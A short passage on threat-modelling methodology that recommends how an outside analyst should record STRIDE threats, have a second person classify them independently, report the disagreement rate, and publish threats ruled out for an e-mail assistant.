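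Every threat in that pilot had a description, an assumption, a STRIDE type and a location in the diagram, which is a good basis for an outsider's entries. The outsider needs to add the category, the evidence, the product version and date, and the observation that would refute the entry. Each assumption should also refer to its row in the assumption register, so that an analyst who corrects the register can find every threat the correction affects.

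A second person should then sort the threats without seeing the first person's categories. Scandariato and colleagues had two experts independently review the first two years' reports, and the experts disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. An outside analysis may produce more disagreement because its evidence is thinner, and the report should give that rate too. The published record should also include the three threats that the analyst of the e-mail assistant ruled out, each with the observation that refuted it, so that a reader who later thinks of one can see why it isn't on the list.
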